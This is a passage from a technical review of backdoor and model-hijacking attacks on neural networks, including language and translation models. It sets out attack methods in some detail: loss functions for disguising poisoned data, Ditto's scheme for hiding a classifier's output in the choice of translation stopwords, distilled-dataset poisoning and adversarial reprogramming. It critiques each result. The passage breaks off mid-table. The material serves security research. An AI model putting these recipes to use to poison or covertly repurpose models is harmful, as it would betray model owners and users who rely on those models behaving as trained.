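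Spare capacity can come from gaps in the data. Suppose inputs have d features but clean inputs vary in only s independent directions, as when every image has a black border. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier then has spare capacity of at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, a random pattern will probably work as a trigger, even if the attacker knows nothing about the clean data. If clean inputs instead fill a convex region of the whole space, a linear classifier has no spare capacity. Any linear rule that gets almost every clean input right must get all of them right.

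A more flexible learner can have spare capacity even when the data has no gaps. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the correct answer switches once from "no" to "yes" as the input increases. A learner that can switch its answer up to five times has four switches left. Each exception at a single point uses two, one to change the answer and one to change it back, so the learner can store two exceptions. These exceptions don't affect accuracy because a single point has zero probability.

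Restricting the learner can remove the spare capacity. In the two-feature example, suppose the learner must give every training example in one class a score of at least 1 and every example in the other a score of at most −1, while keeping the length of its weight vector, √(w_c² + w_t²), at most 1. The clean examples then force the weights to be (1, 0), so the learner can't also fit the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this result for triggers that move an input no further than the gap between the clean data and the best boundary between the classes.

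### A kernel model of the poison's strength

Memorisation capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but not how strongly a given amount of poison affects the model. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies the strength of this effect using kernel ridge regression, which scores a new input's similarity to every training example and predicts a weighted sum of those scores. A penalty λ discourages the model from fitting the training data too closely. Granziol treats this method as an exact model of very wide neural networks.

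He assumes that the m poisoned examples are nearly identical to one another by the model's measure of similarity, and that they all have the same label. He also assumes that clean examples have a negligible effect on how the poison changes the output for a triggered input. The poison then shifts that output by

Δf = k₀ × y × m / (nλ + k × m)

In this formula, n is the total number of training examples, y is the attacker's label as a number, k₀ is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, and k is the similarity of a poisoned example to itself.

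Setting k₀, k and y to 1 and nλ to 50 shows how the effect grows:

| Poisoned examples | Shift in output |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 |

The shift grows almost in proportion to the amount of poison at first, then levels off. This fits Fendley and colleagues' observation that extra poison eventually adds little to attack success.

If λ stays fixed, nλ grows in proportion to the training set, and so does the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. Manoj and Blum find instead that only the number of poisoned examples matters, but their learner chooses the rule with the fewest training errors, whatever its other properties, while Granziol's accepts some error in exchange for a smoother fit. The way an owner trains a model may therefore affect whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training set.

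Granziol also calculates how steeply the output changes when someone alters a triggered input slightly, because steep changes could reveal a trigger. For a common measure of similarity,

squared slope = (r² / ℓ⁴) × (Δf)²

where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poison, and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If ℓ is 1 and r is 0.1, the poison keeps 99.5% of its maximum effect, but the squared slope is only 1% of the squared shift. An attack can therefore be strong while leaving little sign of this kind.

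Granziol tested these predictions on image classifiers, including networks with 110 layers. Attack success rose with the poison rate, and attacks became effective at rates too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature measurements. His slope calculation assumes that triggered inputs lie very close to the poison, so he also looked at the features in the network's last layers, using CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average clean image from each of the nine other classes lay between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the centre of the attacker's class. Adding the trigger reduced this distance to between 1.1 and 1.8. Granziol does not calculate how much the remaining distance affects his formulas.

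He also predicted that a penalty on steep slopes would weaken the backdoor and reduce the model's ability to fit its training data. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, for networks trained with a 2% poison rate.

| Strength of penalty | 90 passes through the data | 450 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 84.2% / 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% / 72.0% | 82.3% / 82.0% |
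| 100,000 | 75.2% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy almost six points lower than the weakest did. Longer training restored some of that accuracy and most of the backdoor. This would be expected if the two behaviours rely on the same ability to fit data. Granziol concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without some loss of expressive power, but his theorem covers only penalties of this kind. In these runs, the attacker had also broken into the training pipeline. Attacks through the data alone were slightly weaker.

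### What the theories leave open for large networks

The theorem of Manoj and Blum depends on VC dimension, which is not very informative for large neural networks. Such networks can fit random labels, as in the experiment Zhao and colleagues describe, so a network could in principle memorise each poisoned image separately. It would then make no errors on the training set but not respond to the trigger in new images. In practice, networks do learn to respond to the trigger, and the theorem does not explain why. Manoj and Blum acknowledge the same limitation for one of their detection results, which does not automatically extend to deep networks. They calculate memorisation capacity only for simple families of rules.

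Granziol's model does not explain why accuracy on clean inputs survives, because it calculates the output only for triggered inputs. It assumes that clean examples hardly influence the poison's effect on those inputs. It also uses a fixed measure of similarity, while a neural network learns its own features during training. His measurements show that the trained network placed triggered images near the attacker's class, but the model assumes this closeness. To explain it, he cites neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples with the same label bunch together late in training.

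The theories show that both behaviours can fit in one model, and they identify conditions that help. Researchers don't yet know how training finds such a solution in a large network, or how much spare capacity that network has.

### From one forced label to a second task

A backdoor need not give every triggered input the same label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe backdoors as a case of multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks together. They specify the attacker's task with two functions, which they call synthesisers:

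- The input synthesiser μ turns an ordinary input x into a triggered input, μ(x).
- The label synthesiser ν takes x and its correct label y and returns the answer the attacker wants, ν(x, y).

A backdoored model should answer y when it receives x, and ν(x, y) when it receives μ(x). In the traffic-sign attack, μ adds a sticker to a stop sign and ν always returns "speed limit". In one version of BadNets, μ adds a bright pixel to a picture of a digit and ν returns the next digit, y + 1. The attacker's answers must come from the labels the model already has, as they do in the hidden digit reader that Salem and colleagues trained. The only difference is that the digit reader's inputs start as pictures of digits instead of the owner's photographs.

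Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this scheme to train several models. The table compares each one with a model that has no backdoor.

| Main task | Hidden task | Main-task accuracy, clean → backdoored | Hidden-task accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | Answer "hen" when one pixel is changed | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% → 95% (add), 1% → 95% (multiply) |
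| Count the faces in a photograph | Identify four particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | Answer "positive" if the review names Ed Wood | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The number reader has learned three behaviours. Given a picture of 73, it normally answers 73. With one trigger in the corner it answers 10, the sum of the digits, and with a different trigger it answers 21, their product. The clean model scores 10% on addition because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote single-digit numbers with a leading zero. The digits of 04, for example, add up to 4, which is also the normal answer.

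The face counter is a harder case. Its ordinary answers are 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more. When a particular pixel is off, the same five labels mean one of four chosen people or none of them. The calculator's hidden answer depends only on the number in the picture, which the network already has to recognise. But a count of faces doesn't show whose faces they are, so the network needs extra features for the hidden task. This may partly explain the lower score of 62%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention that face identification is difficult, that the network and sampling method were not designed for it, and that few training photographs showed any of the four people.

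In all of these experiments, the attacker tampered with the code that calculates the training loss rather than poisoning the data. The tampered code made triggered copies of the owner's examples during training and added their loss to the ordinary loss. The attacker could not see the training data or the finished model. As with other attacks on the training process, the results don't show how much poisoned data an outsider would need.

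### Interference between the tasks

The two tasks require different answers to an input that contains the trigger, so they conflict if such inputs also occur in the main task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore say that naturally occurring triggers must be rare. In the film-review model, the trigger is the name of a director famous for bad films. Genuine reviews that mention him may well be negative, and the model would get those wrong, but few reviews mention him. If five negative reviews out of 5,000 did, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A trigger also has to stand out from ordinary inputs, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that white pixels don't work as triggers in photographs of the Arctic.

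Even when the inputs don't overlap, the tasks share parameters, so a change that helps with one may harm the other. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code dealt with this by changing the weight of each task during training. For each task, it calculated the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises that task's loss fastest. Writing g for the main task's gradient and g* for the hidden task's, it then chose the share α, between 0 and 1, that minimised

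‖α × g + (1 − α) × g*‖²

Suppose g is (2, 0) and g* is (0, 1). The best α is 0.2, which gives a combined gradient of (0.4, 0.8). A small step against this gradient lowers both losses at the same rate. If g and g* point in exactly opposite directions, the best combination is zero, because no small step can lower both losses.

They compared this method with fixed, equal weights on the number reader:

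| Weighting | Reading numbers | Multiplying digits | Adding digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Adjusted during training | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov claim an improvement of at least three points on the main task, but these figures show about one and a half. The network learned all three tasks even with fixed loss weights, so careful balancing helped but was not essential. They also tried putting a fixed share of triggered examples in each training batch, and their adjustable method did better than every share they tested. An attacker who can only supply data has less control over the balance, because they have to choose the number of poisoned examples before training.

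Interference can also gradually erase a backdoor after the model has learned it. In federated learning, honest participants keep updating the shared model after an attacker has left. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that these updates weaken a backdoor that is tightly coupled to the main task. Their attack, designed to separate the two tasks, lasted longer than the earlier attacks they compared it with. But they did not measure the coupling, so some other difference between the attacks could explain the result.

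## How can a model be given a complete second task?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov taught a model that reads numbers to add and multiply by tampering with its training code. Salem and colleagues added a second task through the training data alone, in an attack called model hijacking. They assumed that the attacker can add examples to the training set but knows nothing about the network trained on them.

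### Four requirements

Salem and colleagues consider an attack successful if it meets four requirements:

1. The hijacked model does its main task about as well as a clean model, or better.
2. The attacker's training images look like the owner's.
3. The model classifies disguised images correctly for the attacker's task.
4. The model does little better than guessing on the same images without the disguise.

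The disguise helps hide the attack from an owner who looks through the training data. The last requirement helps hide it from an owner who happens to try the finished model on a plain picture of a digit, because a photograph sorter that answered "cat" to every 3 would look suspicious.

The simplest attack is to add digits to the training data without disguising them. Salem and colleagues call this the naive attack and use it as a baseline because it shows how well a network can learn both tasks when the attacker makes no compromises for secrecy.

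### Mapping the labels

To assign an object label to each digit, Salem and colleagues pair the two lists by position and ignore what the labels mean:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | airplane | automobile | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |

Before training, the attacker disguises a picture of a 3, labels it "cat" and adds it to the training set, then does the same with thousands of other pictures of digits, using a table that pairs each digit with a label. Once the model is in use, the attacker disguises a new digit and submits it. If the model outputs "horse", the attacker looks up "horse" in the table and finds that the digit is a 7. When other users submit photographs, "horse" still means that the photograph shows a horse.

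The table can only be read backwards if no two digits share a label, so the second task can't have more classes than the main task has labels. Suppose the main task has K labels and the second task has M equally common classes, with M larger than K. The attacker has to translate each label into one class, so at most K of the M classes can ever come out:

highest possible accuracy on the second task = K / M

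A model with ten labels could therefore score at most 10/43, or 23%, on a second task with 43 equally common classes.

Salem and colleagues tried to get around this limit with two queries. The attacker sorts the classes into groups, and the model's first answer identifies the group. The attacker then adds a coloured square for that group and resubmits the image, and the second answer identifies the class within it. With ten labels, two answers could in principle distinguish 100 classes. But when they tried this with digits on a CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate fell below 30%. If the two answers were equally reliable and their errors independent, each was right less than 55% of the time.

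### The Camouflager

Salem and colleagues disguise the attacker's images with a neural network they call the Camouflager. One encoder turns the attacker's image, x_h, into a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same with an ordinary image, x_o, from a collection that resembles the owner's data. The Camouflager joins the two lists, and a decoder turns the result into the disguised image, x_c.

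Training the Camouflager minimises the sum of two losses:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. F is an image network that somebody else has trained, and F(x) is the list of features it calculates for image x in its second-to-last layer.

- The visual loss, ‖x_c − x_o‖, compares pixels. On its own, it would make the Camouflager return the ordinary photograph unchanged.
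- The semantic loss, ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖, compares features. On its own, it would favour an image that looks the same as the digit to network F, such as the digit itself.

The sum favours an image whose pixels are close to a photograph's and whose features are close to a digit's. *Poison Frogs!* used the same idea to move one image towards one target, but the Camouflager learns to do it for any new image. Salem and colleagues randomly re-pair the images on every pass through the data, so that the Camouflager learns to combine any digit with any photograph.

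The attacker doesn't have the owner's network, so F has to be a different one. Salem and colleagues used MobileNetV2 for F and attacked a model of another design, ResNet18. The attack therefore depends on the two networks picking up similar features.

They call the version with two losses the Chameleon attack. It worked less well when both sets of images were complex, as with faces and everyday objects, because the disguised image's features stayed too close to those of the ordinary image. The Adverse Chameleon attack adds a third term to the loss:

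− ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the disguised image's features move away from those of the ordinary image. Suppose F gives a single number, 2 for the ordinary image and 6 for the attacker's. Moving the disguised image's feature from 3 to 5 lowers the semantic loss from 3 to 1. With the third term included, the same move lowers the combined loss from 2 to −2, which is twice as large a drop.

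The third term can't push the features away without limit. By the triangle inequality,

‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖ − ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖ ≥ −‖F(x_h) − F(x_o)‖

and the left-hand side already reaches this minimum when the disguised image has exactly the attacker's features. In the example, moving beyond 6 brings no further gain.

Someone who checked the labels of the disguised images would still find mistakes. For example, a disguised 3 might look like a photograph of a horse but have the label "cat". Salem and colleagues also acknowledge that the disguised images have unnatural-looking marks.

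### What the first attacks achieved

Salem and colleagues used three datasets: MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity portraits). For CelebA, they combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy make-up, a smile and a slightly open mouth) into eight classes. They used the Chameleon attack to hide digits and the Adverse Chameleon attack for the other tasks, normally with 40,000 disguised images.

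| Main task | Second task | Main-task accuracy, clean → hijacked | Second task, no disguise | Second task, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 89.7% → 89.2% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| CelebA | Digits | 80.4% → 81.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 89.7% → 85.9% | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% → 84.2% | 86.8% | 56.8% |

The paper is inconsistent about the two harder cases. Its introduction gives 58.6% instead of 56.8%, and one passage swaps the two pairs of datasets. The table follows the paper's conclusion and its later experiments, which agree with each other.

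Hijacking appears to lose almost no accuracy on digits, but reading digits is an easy task. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, a clean model scores 89.7%, and a face model that learned the same task from undisguised photographs scored 86.8%, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. Disguising the photographs lowered the score by a further 30 points, probably because an image that has to look like a face can't carry enough detail to tell ten kinds of object apart.

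Hiding the face task worked better, at 73.7%, compared with about 80% for a clean model trained only on faces. But it lowered the main-task score by 3.8 points, which Salem and colleagues call negligible. If the test set had the usual 10,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, so the drop would be more than twelve standard errors. An owner who knew a clean model's expected score would notice. In both attacks on face models, main-task accuracy went up. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the extra data reducing overfitting.

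The face models also seem to break the limit on labels. A model with eight labels can't score above about 80% on ten equally common digits, but one scored 99.5%. Either the network had at least ten outputs or the test left out some digits, and Salem and colleagues don't say which.

The harder task also needed more poison. With 20,000 disguised faces instead of 40,000, the attack success rate fell from 73.7% to 63.2%. The choice of F mattered even for digits, where replacing MobileNetV2 with MnasNet lowered the success rate from 99% to 80.7%. An attacker with no access to the owner's model couldn't measure this effect in advance. But a Camouflager trained for CIFAR-10 also worked against a model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with success rates of 99.5% for digits and 76.3% for faces.

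Without the disguise, the hijacked models got about 10% of digits right, no better than guessing, and fewer than 20% of faces. The disguise also reduced the digits' average distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 photograph from 0.93 to 0.51.

### Hiding the answer in a translation

These attacks worked only on image classifiers. A translation model has no list of labels, but most sentences have several good translations. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) hides the attacker's answer in the choice between them. Its attack, Ditto, can make a model translate a film review from English into German while also indicating whether the review is positive.

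The attacker first divides German stopwords, common words such as "und" and "mit", into one list per class. With 232 stopwords and two classes, each list has 116 words. The attacker then takes a film review, leaves the English unchanged and gets a German version from a public translator. Next, the attacker alters the German so that it contains more words from the list for the review's class. A masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it, suggests words to substitute or insert. For each candidate sentence, Ditto calculates

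score = similarity to the original translation + listed words / total words

It keeps the best candidate and repeats the process, five times for short film reviews and up to 25 times for long ones. Suppose a 20-word translation contains six words from the right list, so the second part of its score is 0.30. Swapping in a seventh raises that part to 0.35, so the swap is worthwhile if it lowers the similarity by less than 0.05.

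Once the owner has trained on these pairs, the attacker submits an ordinary review and counts the stopwords in the translation. The class whose list has the higher total wins. Rarer words count slightly more, because each word has the weight

1 − (occurrences of the word / occurrences of all stopwords)

A word that made up 8% of all stopword occurrences would have a weight of 0.92, and a very rare one a weight close to 1. Since no word makes up a large share, the result is close to a simple count.

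Si and colleagues attacked three kinds of text generator. They scored translations with BLEU, which compares the wording with a human translation, and summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. Higher is better for both. They scored the third kind, which continues a text, by perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

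| Main task | Second task | Main-task score, clean → hijacked | Second task, separate model | Second task, hijacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Film reviews, 2 classes | 28.47 → 28.16 | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| Translation | Tweets, 3 classes | 28.47 → 28.52 | 69.1% | 55.3% |
| Translation | News topics, 4 classes | 28.47 → 29.01 | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Summarising | Long film reviews, 2 classes | 40.39 → 40.40 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
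| Continuing a text | Film reviews, 2 classes | 12.66 → 14.05 | 94.4% | 67.5% |

Performance on the main task barely dropped except in the text-continuation model, where the attack was also weakest. Si and colleagues suggest that text continuation gives the model so much freedom that its output often strays from the prompt and so contains fewer of the listed words.

The altered sentences were often clumsy. In one training summary, "who becomes his slave" became "whom becomes an slave". For short film reviews, Ditto changed more than half of the words in each translation. A single round of changes altered only a quarter of the words, but the attacker's success rate was 53%, close to guessing. Si and colleagues argue that web text contains plenty of grammatical errors anyway.

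Ditto does not require the attacker to disguise the input, so the attacker's queries look like anyone else's. However, other people who translate film reviews also get the altered wording. Si and colleagues tested the hijacked model's translations of the attacker's kind of text against the public translator's versions. For tweets, BLEU fell from 36.3 to 31.0. For news articles, it rose from 18.4 to 34.7, perhaps because the clean model had seen little text of that kind.

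The film-review attack on the translator used 63,450 poisoned examples in a training set of about 4.6 million, or 1.4%. The paper gives this as 0.0139%, apparently because of a misplaced percent sign. With half as many examples, success fell to 75.8%, and with a tenth as many, it was close to chance. If Si and colleagues used all 63,450 reviews against the summarising model, which had a smaller training set, the reviews made up about 18% of its data.

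They also gave the translator the film-review, tweet and news tasks together, and it did each about as well as when it had only that one. They report a poison rate below 1%, but the three full training sets total 229,065 examples, which would make the rate about 4.8%.

Word lists also remove the limit on the number of classes, because the code no longer depends on the main task's labels. With four classes, each list would have 58 words. Lists of five words per class gave a success rate of 80.9% for film reviews, so many more classes may be possible. Si and colleagues tested no more than four.

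### A text task inside an image classifier

Both tasks use text in Ditto and images in the earlier attacks. *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) instead hides a text task inside an image classifier. The attacker turns a sentence into a picture that looks like an ordinary photograph, and the label the classifier gives the picture corresponds to the sentence's class.

They make these pictures with a network called the Blender. A language model, BERT, turns the sentence into a list of features. A small network reshapes the features to fit an image, and an encoder and decoder blend them into a photograph. As in the Camouflager, a visual loss keeps the result close to the photograph. The semantic loss needs an extra step because text features and image features have different sizes and meanings. If t is the reshaped list of text features and x_f the blended picture, the loss is

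‖g(t) − F(x_f)‖²

Here F is an existing image network, and g converts text features to image features. The attacker trains g together with the Blender.

Zhang and colleagues hid two text tasks, each with five classes, in image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of everyday objects. Accuracy at sorting Chinese news articles by topic was 94% or 95% in all three, about a point below a text classifier trained on the full data. Accuracy at predicting reviewers' star ratings was only 65% to 68%, but the text classifier did just one to four points better, so most of the shortfall is due to the difficulty of the task. Main-task accuracy stayed within two points of a clean model's.

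These results required 5,000 poisoned pictures. These pictures made up about 8% of the training data for MNIST and 9% for CIFAR-10, but half of it for STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images of its own. Hiding the star ratings in a CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 pictures gave a success rate below 60%, and using more than 5,000 worked no better than using 5,000.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the digits are still visible in the disguised photographs from the first hijacking paper. Nobody could read the hidden sentence in Zhang and colleagues' own photographs, although faint marks remain.

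In this attack, the attacker has to run BERT on every sentence before querying the image classifier. BERT does the difficult part, and the classifier only has to sort the marks that the Blender leaves in the picture, without processing any words. When Zhang and colleagues skipped tuning BERT on the reviews, the attack success rate dropped sharply. Because the attack depends on BERT, it is weak evidence that an image classifier can learn to understand text. This dependence also limits how much computing an attacker could save by using someone else's model.

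This may also explain a result that surprised Zhang and colleagues. They expected the attack to fail on a very simple network that reached only 53% on its main task, because they thought it had no spare capacity, but the attack worked well. Sorting a few kinds of mark may need little capacity. A low main-task score also doesn't prove that a network has no spare capacity, because a simple network can be badly suited to recognising photographs and still have room to learn other things.

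### Reading the scores instead of the label

For image classifiers, the limit on classes remained as long as the attacker saw only the label. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed it by using the scores behind the label. A classifier calculates a score (a logit) for each label and answers with the label that scores highest. Suppose a model with the labels "cat" and "dog" gives two images the scores (2, 1) and (5, 1). It labels both "cat", but an attacker who can see the scores can tell the images apart and assign them to different classes in the second task.

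Their attacker adds a private layer that converts the main task's scores into scores for the second task. The attacker alternates between training the model on its main task and training the model and private layer together on the second. The attacker also learns a fixed noise pattern to add to the second task's images, which makes them more like the main task's. After training, the attacker keeps the private layer and gives the owner the rest of the model, which has the expected labels and no visible additions.

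This is model poisoning, so the attacker has to run the training. They also need the deployed model to return its scores, but they don't need to disguise their training images, because the owner never sees them.

He and colleagues report accuracy as ratios. The main-task ratio is the hijacked model's accuracy on the main task divided by a clean model's. The second-task ratio is the hijacked model's accuracy on the second task divided by that of a model trained only for that task. The table gives results for ResNet18.

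| Main task (labels) | Second task (classes) | Main-task ratio | Second-task ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43) | House-number digits (10) | 99.5% | 94.2% |
| House-number digits (10) | Traffic signs (43) | 98.6% | 85.0% |
| Handwritten digits (10) | Traffic signs (43) | 99.7% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | CIFAR-10 (10) | 101.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | CIFAR-100 (100) | 97.6% | 65.4% |

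The ratio compares the poisoned model's accuracy on the hidden task with the accuracy of a model trained only on that task. If a model trained only on CIFAR-100 scored 75%, a ratio of 65.4% would mean that the poisoned model got 49% of the images right. That would still be far above 10%, the most an attacker could get from ten labels alone. A larger network, ResNet34, raised the two lowest ratios to 73.3% and 69.7%.

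He and colleagues also tested how much the private layer and the noise contribute, but they used two tasks with ten classes each, where a label mapping would have been enough. With ResNet18, the second-task ratio was 92.2% with neither addition and 94.7% with both. The test doesn't show how much the private layer helps when the second task has more classes, which is what the layer is for.

### Hijacking through a small synthetic dataset

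Attackers who can only supply data have usually needed thousands of examples. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut this to 50 images per class by attacking people who train on distilled datasets. Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a small synthetic one from which a model can learn much of the same material. Distilled datasets suit transfer learning, in which someone takes a network that has learned general features and trains it further for a new task. In this attack, the victim downloads a distilled dataset prepared by the attacker.

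The attacker starts with disguised images, made by a network much like the Camouflager but with adjustable weights on the visual and semantic losses. The attacker cuts each image into patches and scores each patch on how realistic it looks and how clearly it shows its class, then combines four high-scoring patches into one synthetic image. Finally, the attacker replaces the single label with soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes.

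Finally, the attacker adjusts the small dataset so that training on it changes a network in much the same way as training on all the disguised images. If training on the full set moves the parameters from θ_start to θ_end, and training on the small set from the same starting point reaches θ_small, the attacker minimises

‖θ_small − θ_end‖² / ‖θ_start − θ_end‖²

A value of 0 means both sets lead to the same parameters, and a value of 1 means training on the small set has brought the network no closer to θ_end. If training on the full set moves the parameters 10 units and training on the small set leaves them 3 units from θ_end, the value is 0.09. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, performance on the second task was much worse.

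In their main experiments, the attack success rate was above 96% for second tasks with ten classes and above 64% for those with 100. Main-task accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than for a model trained on a clean distilled dataset. But both models were much less accurate than one trained on full data. A ResNet-18 with digits as its second task scored 67.8% on CIFAR-10, while the clean model that Salem and colleagues trained on the full dataset scored 89.7%. A victim who had accepted lower accuracy in exchange for a small dataset would see nothing unusual.

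The attack also worked on network designs that the attacker hadn't used to prepare the data. Three other designs scored between 63.9% and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and between 95.5% and 97.9% on digits.

The poison rate is 100% despite the small number of images, because the victim trains only on the attacker's dataset. When Shi and colleagues mixed in real images, the attack success rate fell only slightly as long as real images made up no more than half of the training data, but it dropped sharply once they made up more than 70%. The attack therefore suits an attacker who supplies most of the dataset. These results don't show that 500 images hidden in someone else's large training set would be enough.

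### Is a backdoor a special case?

Salem and colleagues claim that a backdoor is a special case of hijacking, and this holds for a simple backdoor. The attacker's inputs are the owner's images, the trigger is the disguise, and the second task is to give every image the same label. A backdoored traffic-sign model then meets the requirements on main-task accuracy and attack success, apart from the small losses that Gu and colleagues measured. A stop sign with a sticker still looks like one of the owner's images. Without the trigger, a model with ten equally common classes gives the attacker's label to about one image in ten, which is no better than guessing.

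A backdoored model only has to detect the trigger, while a hijacked model also has to tell the attacker's inputs apart from one another. This probably explains part of why hijacking takes more poison. Liao and colleagues needed about 1% of the training data for a backdoor, while 20,000 disguised faces, more than a quarter of the data, were too few for the best result on the face task.

One can also argue the reverse, that hijacking is a kind of backdoor. Shi and colleagues deny that their attack is a backdoor, partly because it uses no trigger. But in Salem and colleagues' experiments, a model correctly classified 99% of disguised digits and only about 10% of plain ones, so it must be responding to something the Camouflager adds to the image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define backdoors broadly enough to include this, since their input synthesiser can be any function that alters an input. Whether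 hijacking is a kind of backdoor or the reverse depends on whether a trigger has to be a fixed mark.

Ditto is harder to fit into either definition, because the attacker doesn't alter the input and the model does both tasks in the same answer. But the model seems to use the type of text as a cue. Si and colleagues trained one model on two sets of film reviews, one of single sentences and one of long reviews. They swapped the word lists for one set, so that words meaning "positive" in one meant "negative" in the other. Attack success fell by only 1.0 and 2.6 points compared with using the same lists for both, so the model must have distinguished the two kinds of review.

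## Is poisoning needed to repurpose a model?

The photograph classifier that Salem and colleagues hijacked correctly identified 99% of disguised digits. The poisoning explains this result only if a clean photograph classifier couldn't have done the same. A network that can tell cats from trucks already responds to edges, curves and textures, which also help to tell a 3 from an 8. If an attacker can use these responses without changing the network's training data, poisoning has little benefit and adds a risk of getting caught.

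### Adversarial reprogramming

Three years before that attack, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, gave finished image classifiers new tasks without changing any of their parameters. Their targets were six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. To make such a network read digits, the attacker takes four steps:

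1. Assign one of the network's labels to each digit, as in hijacking.
2. Place a small picture of a digit in the middle of an image of the size the network expects.
3. Fill the rest of the image with a coloured pattern, and adjust the pattern on many example digits until the network tends to answer with the assigned labels.
4. Freeze the pattern, put it around each new digit, and translate the network's label back into a digit.

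The pattern, or "adversarial program", is the same for every digit. The attacker finds it by minimising the average of

−log p(m(y) | x + P) + λ‖W‖², where P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

In this formula, x is the full-size image with only the digit in it, y is the digit, m(y) is the label assigned to that digit, and p is the probability the network gives that label. W holds the numbers the attacker adjusts. M is 0 in the middle of the image and 1 in the border, so the pattern does not change the digit, and tanh keeps the pattern within the range of normal pixel values. The last term discourages extreme values of W. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the attacker adjusts the border instead of the network. The attacker needs the network's parameters to calculate the adjustments.

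A fixed border around the image can't repurpose a linear model, because it adds the same constant c to every score. Suppose the model's score is x + c and the attacker wants to reverse its answers, so that an input of +1 scores below zero and an input of −1 scores above it. Then c would have to be both below −1 and above 1, which is impossible. In a deep network, the border can change how the model responds to the middle of the image.

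Guessing would give 10% on each of these tasks:

| New task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count between 1 and 10 squares | 97.6–99.99% |
| Read digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| Read digits whose pixels are shuffled | 96.8–97.2% |
| Sort CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6–69.1% |
| Read digits, using networks with random parameters | 10.3–45.4% for five networks, 93.3% for the sixth |

The shuffled digits have no lines or curves, so what the networks learned from real images doesn't explain the success. Training still mattered, because most of the untrained networks did badly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks may have done badly for a simple reason, such as badly scaled starting parameters.

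The CIFAR-10 scores from reprogramming are higher than the 56.8% that Salem and colleagues got by hiding the same task in a face model. The two experiments used different networks, and the reprogramming attacker knew the network's parameters and had no need for disguise. But the comparison shows that poisoning isn't necessarily the more powerful method.

Reprogramming is also limited because a single pattern has to work for every input. It does best when the pixel changes that reduce the error on one input also reduce it on others. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) summarises an analysis in which success depends on this alignment and on the number of values in each input. It also cites a version of the attack that needs only queries to the model and can outperform retraining it when examples are scarce. Salem and colleagues point out that an owner who discovers the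 pattern can easily block it.

### Reading a second task from an untouched model

*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that repurposes a model without changing the model or its input. The attacker needs at least one labelled example of each class in the second task. The attacker sends these examples to the model and records the scores it gives its own labels. To classify a new input, the attacker finds the example with the most similar scores and assigns its class to the input.

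Suppose a model that recognises emotions gives scores for anger, fear and happiness. A reference photograph of Anna gets (4, 1, 0), one of Ben gets (1, 3, 2), and a new photograph gets (3, 1, 1). The new scores are 1.4 units from Anna's and 3 from Ben's, so the attacker concludes the photograph shows Anna. If the attacker can see inside the network, the same method works on its features, which usually hold more information. Using the scores also removes the limit on the number of classes, as in the attack by He and colleagues.

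In one test, Ghorbel and colleagues trained models to judge age, gender or ethnicity from a photograph of a face, then tried to extract the other two attributes. These are the results for a network called ResNet-9:

| Main task | Second task | Chance | Clean model, scores | Clean model, features | Openly poisoned model |
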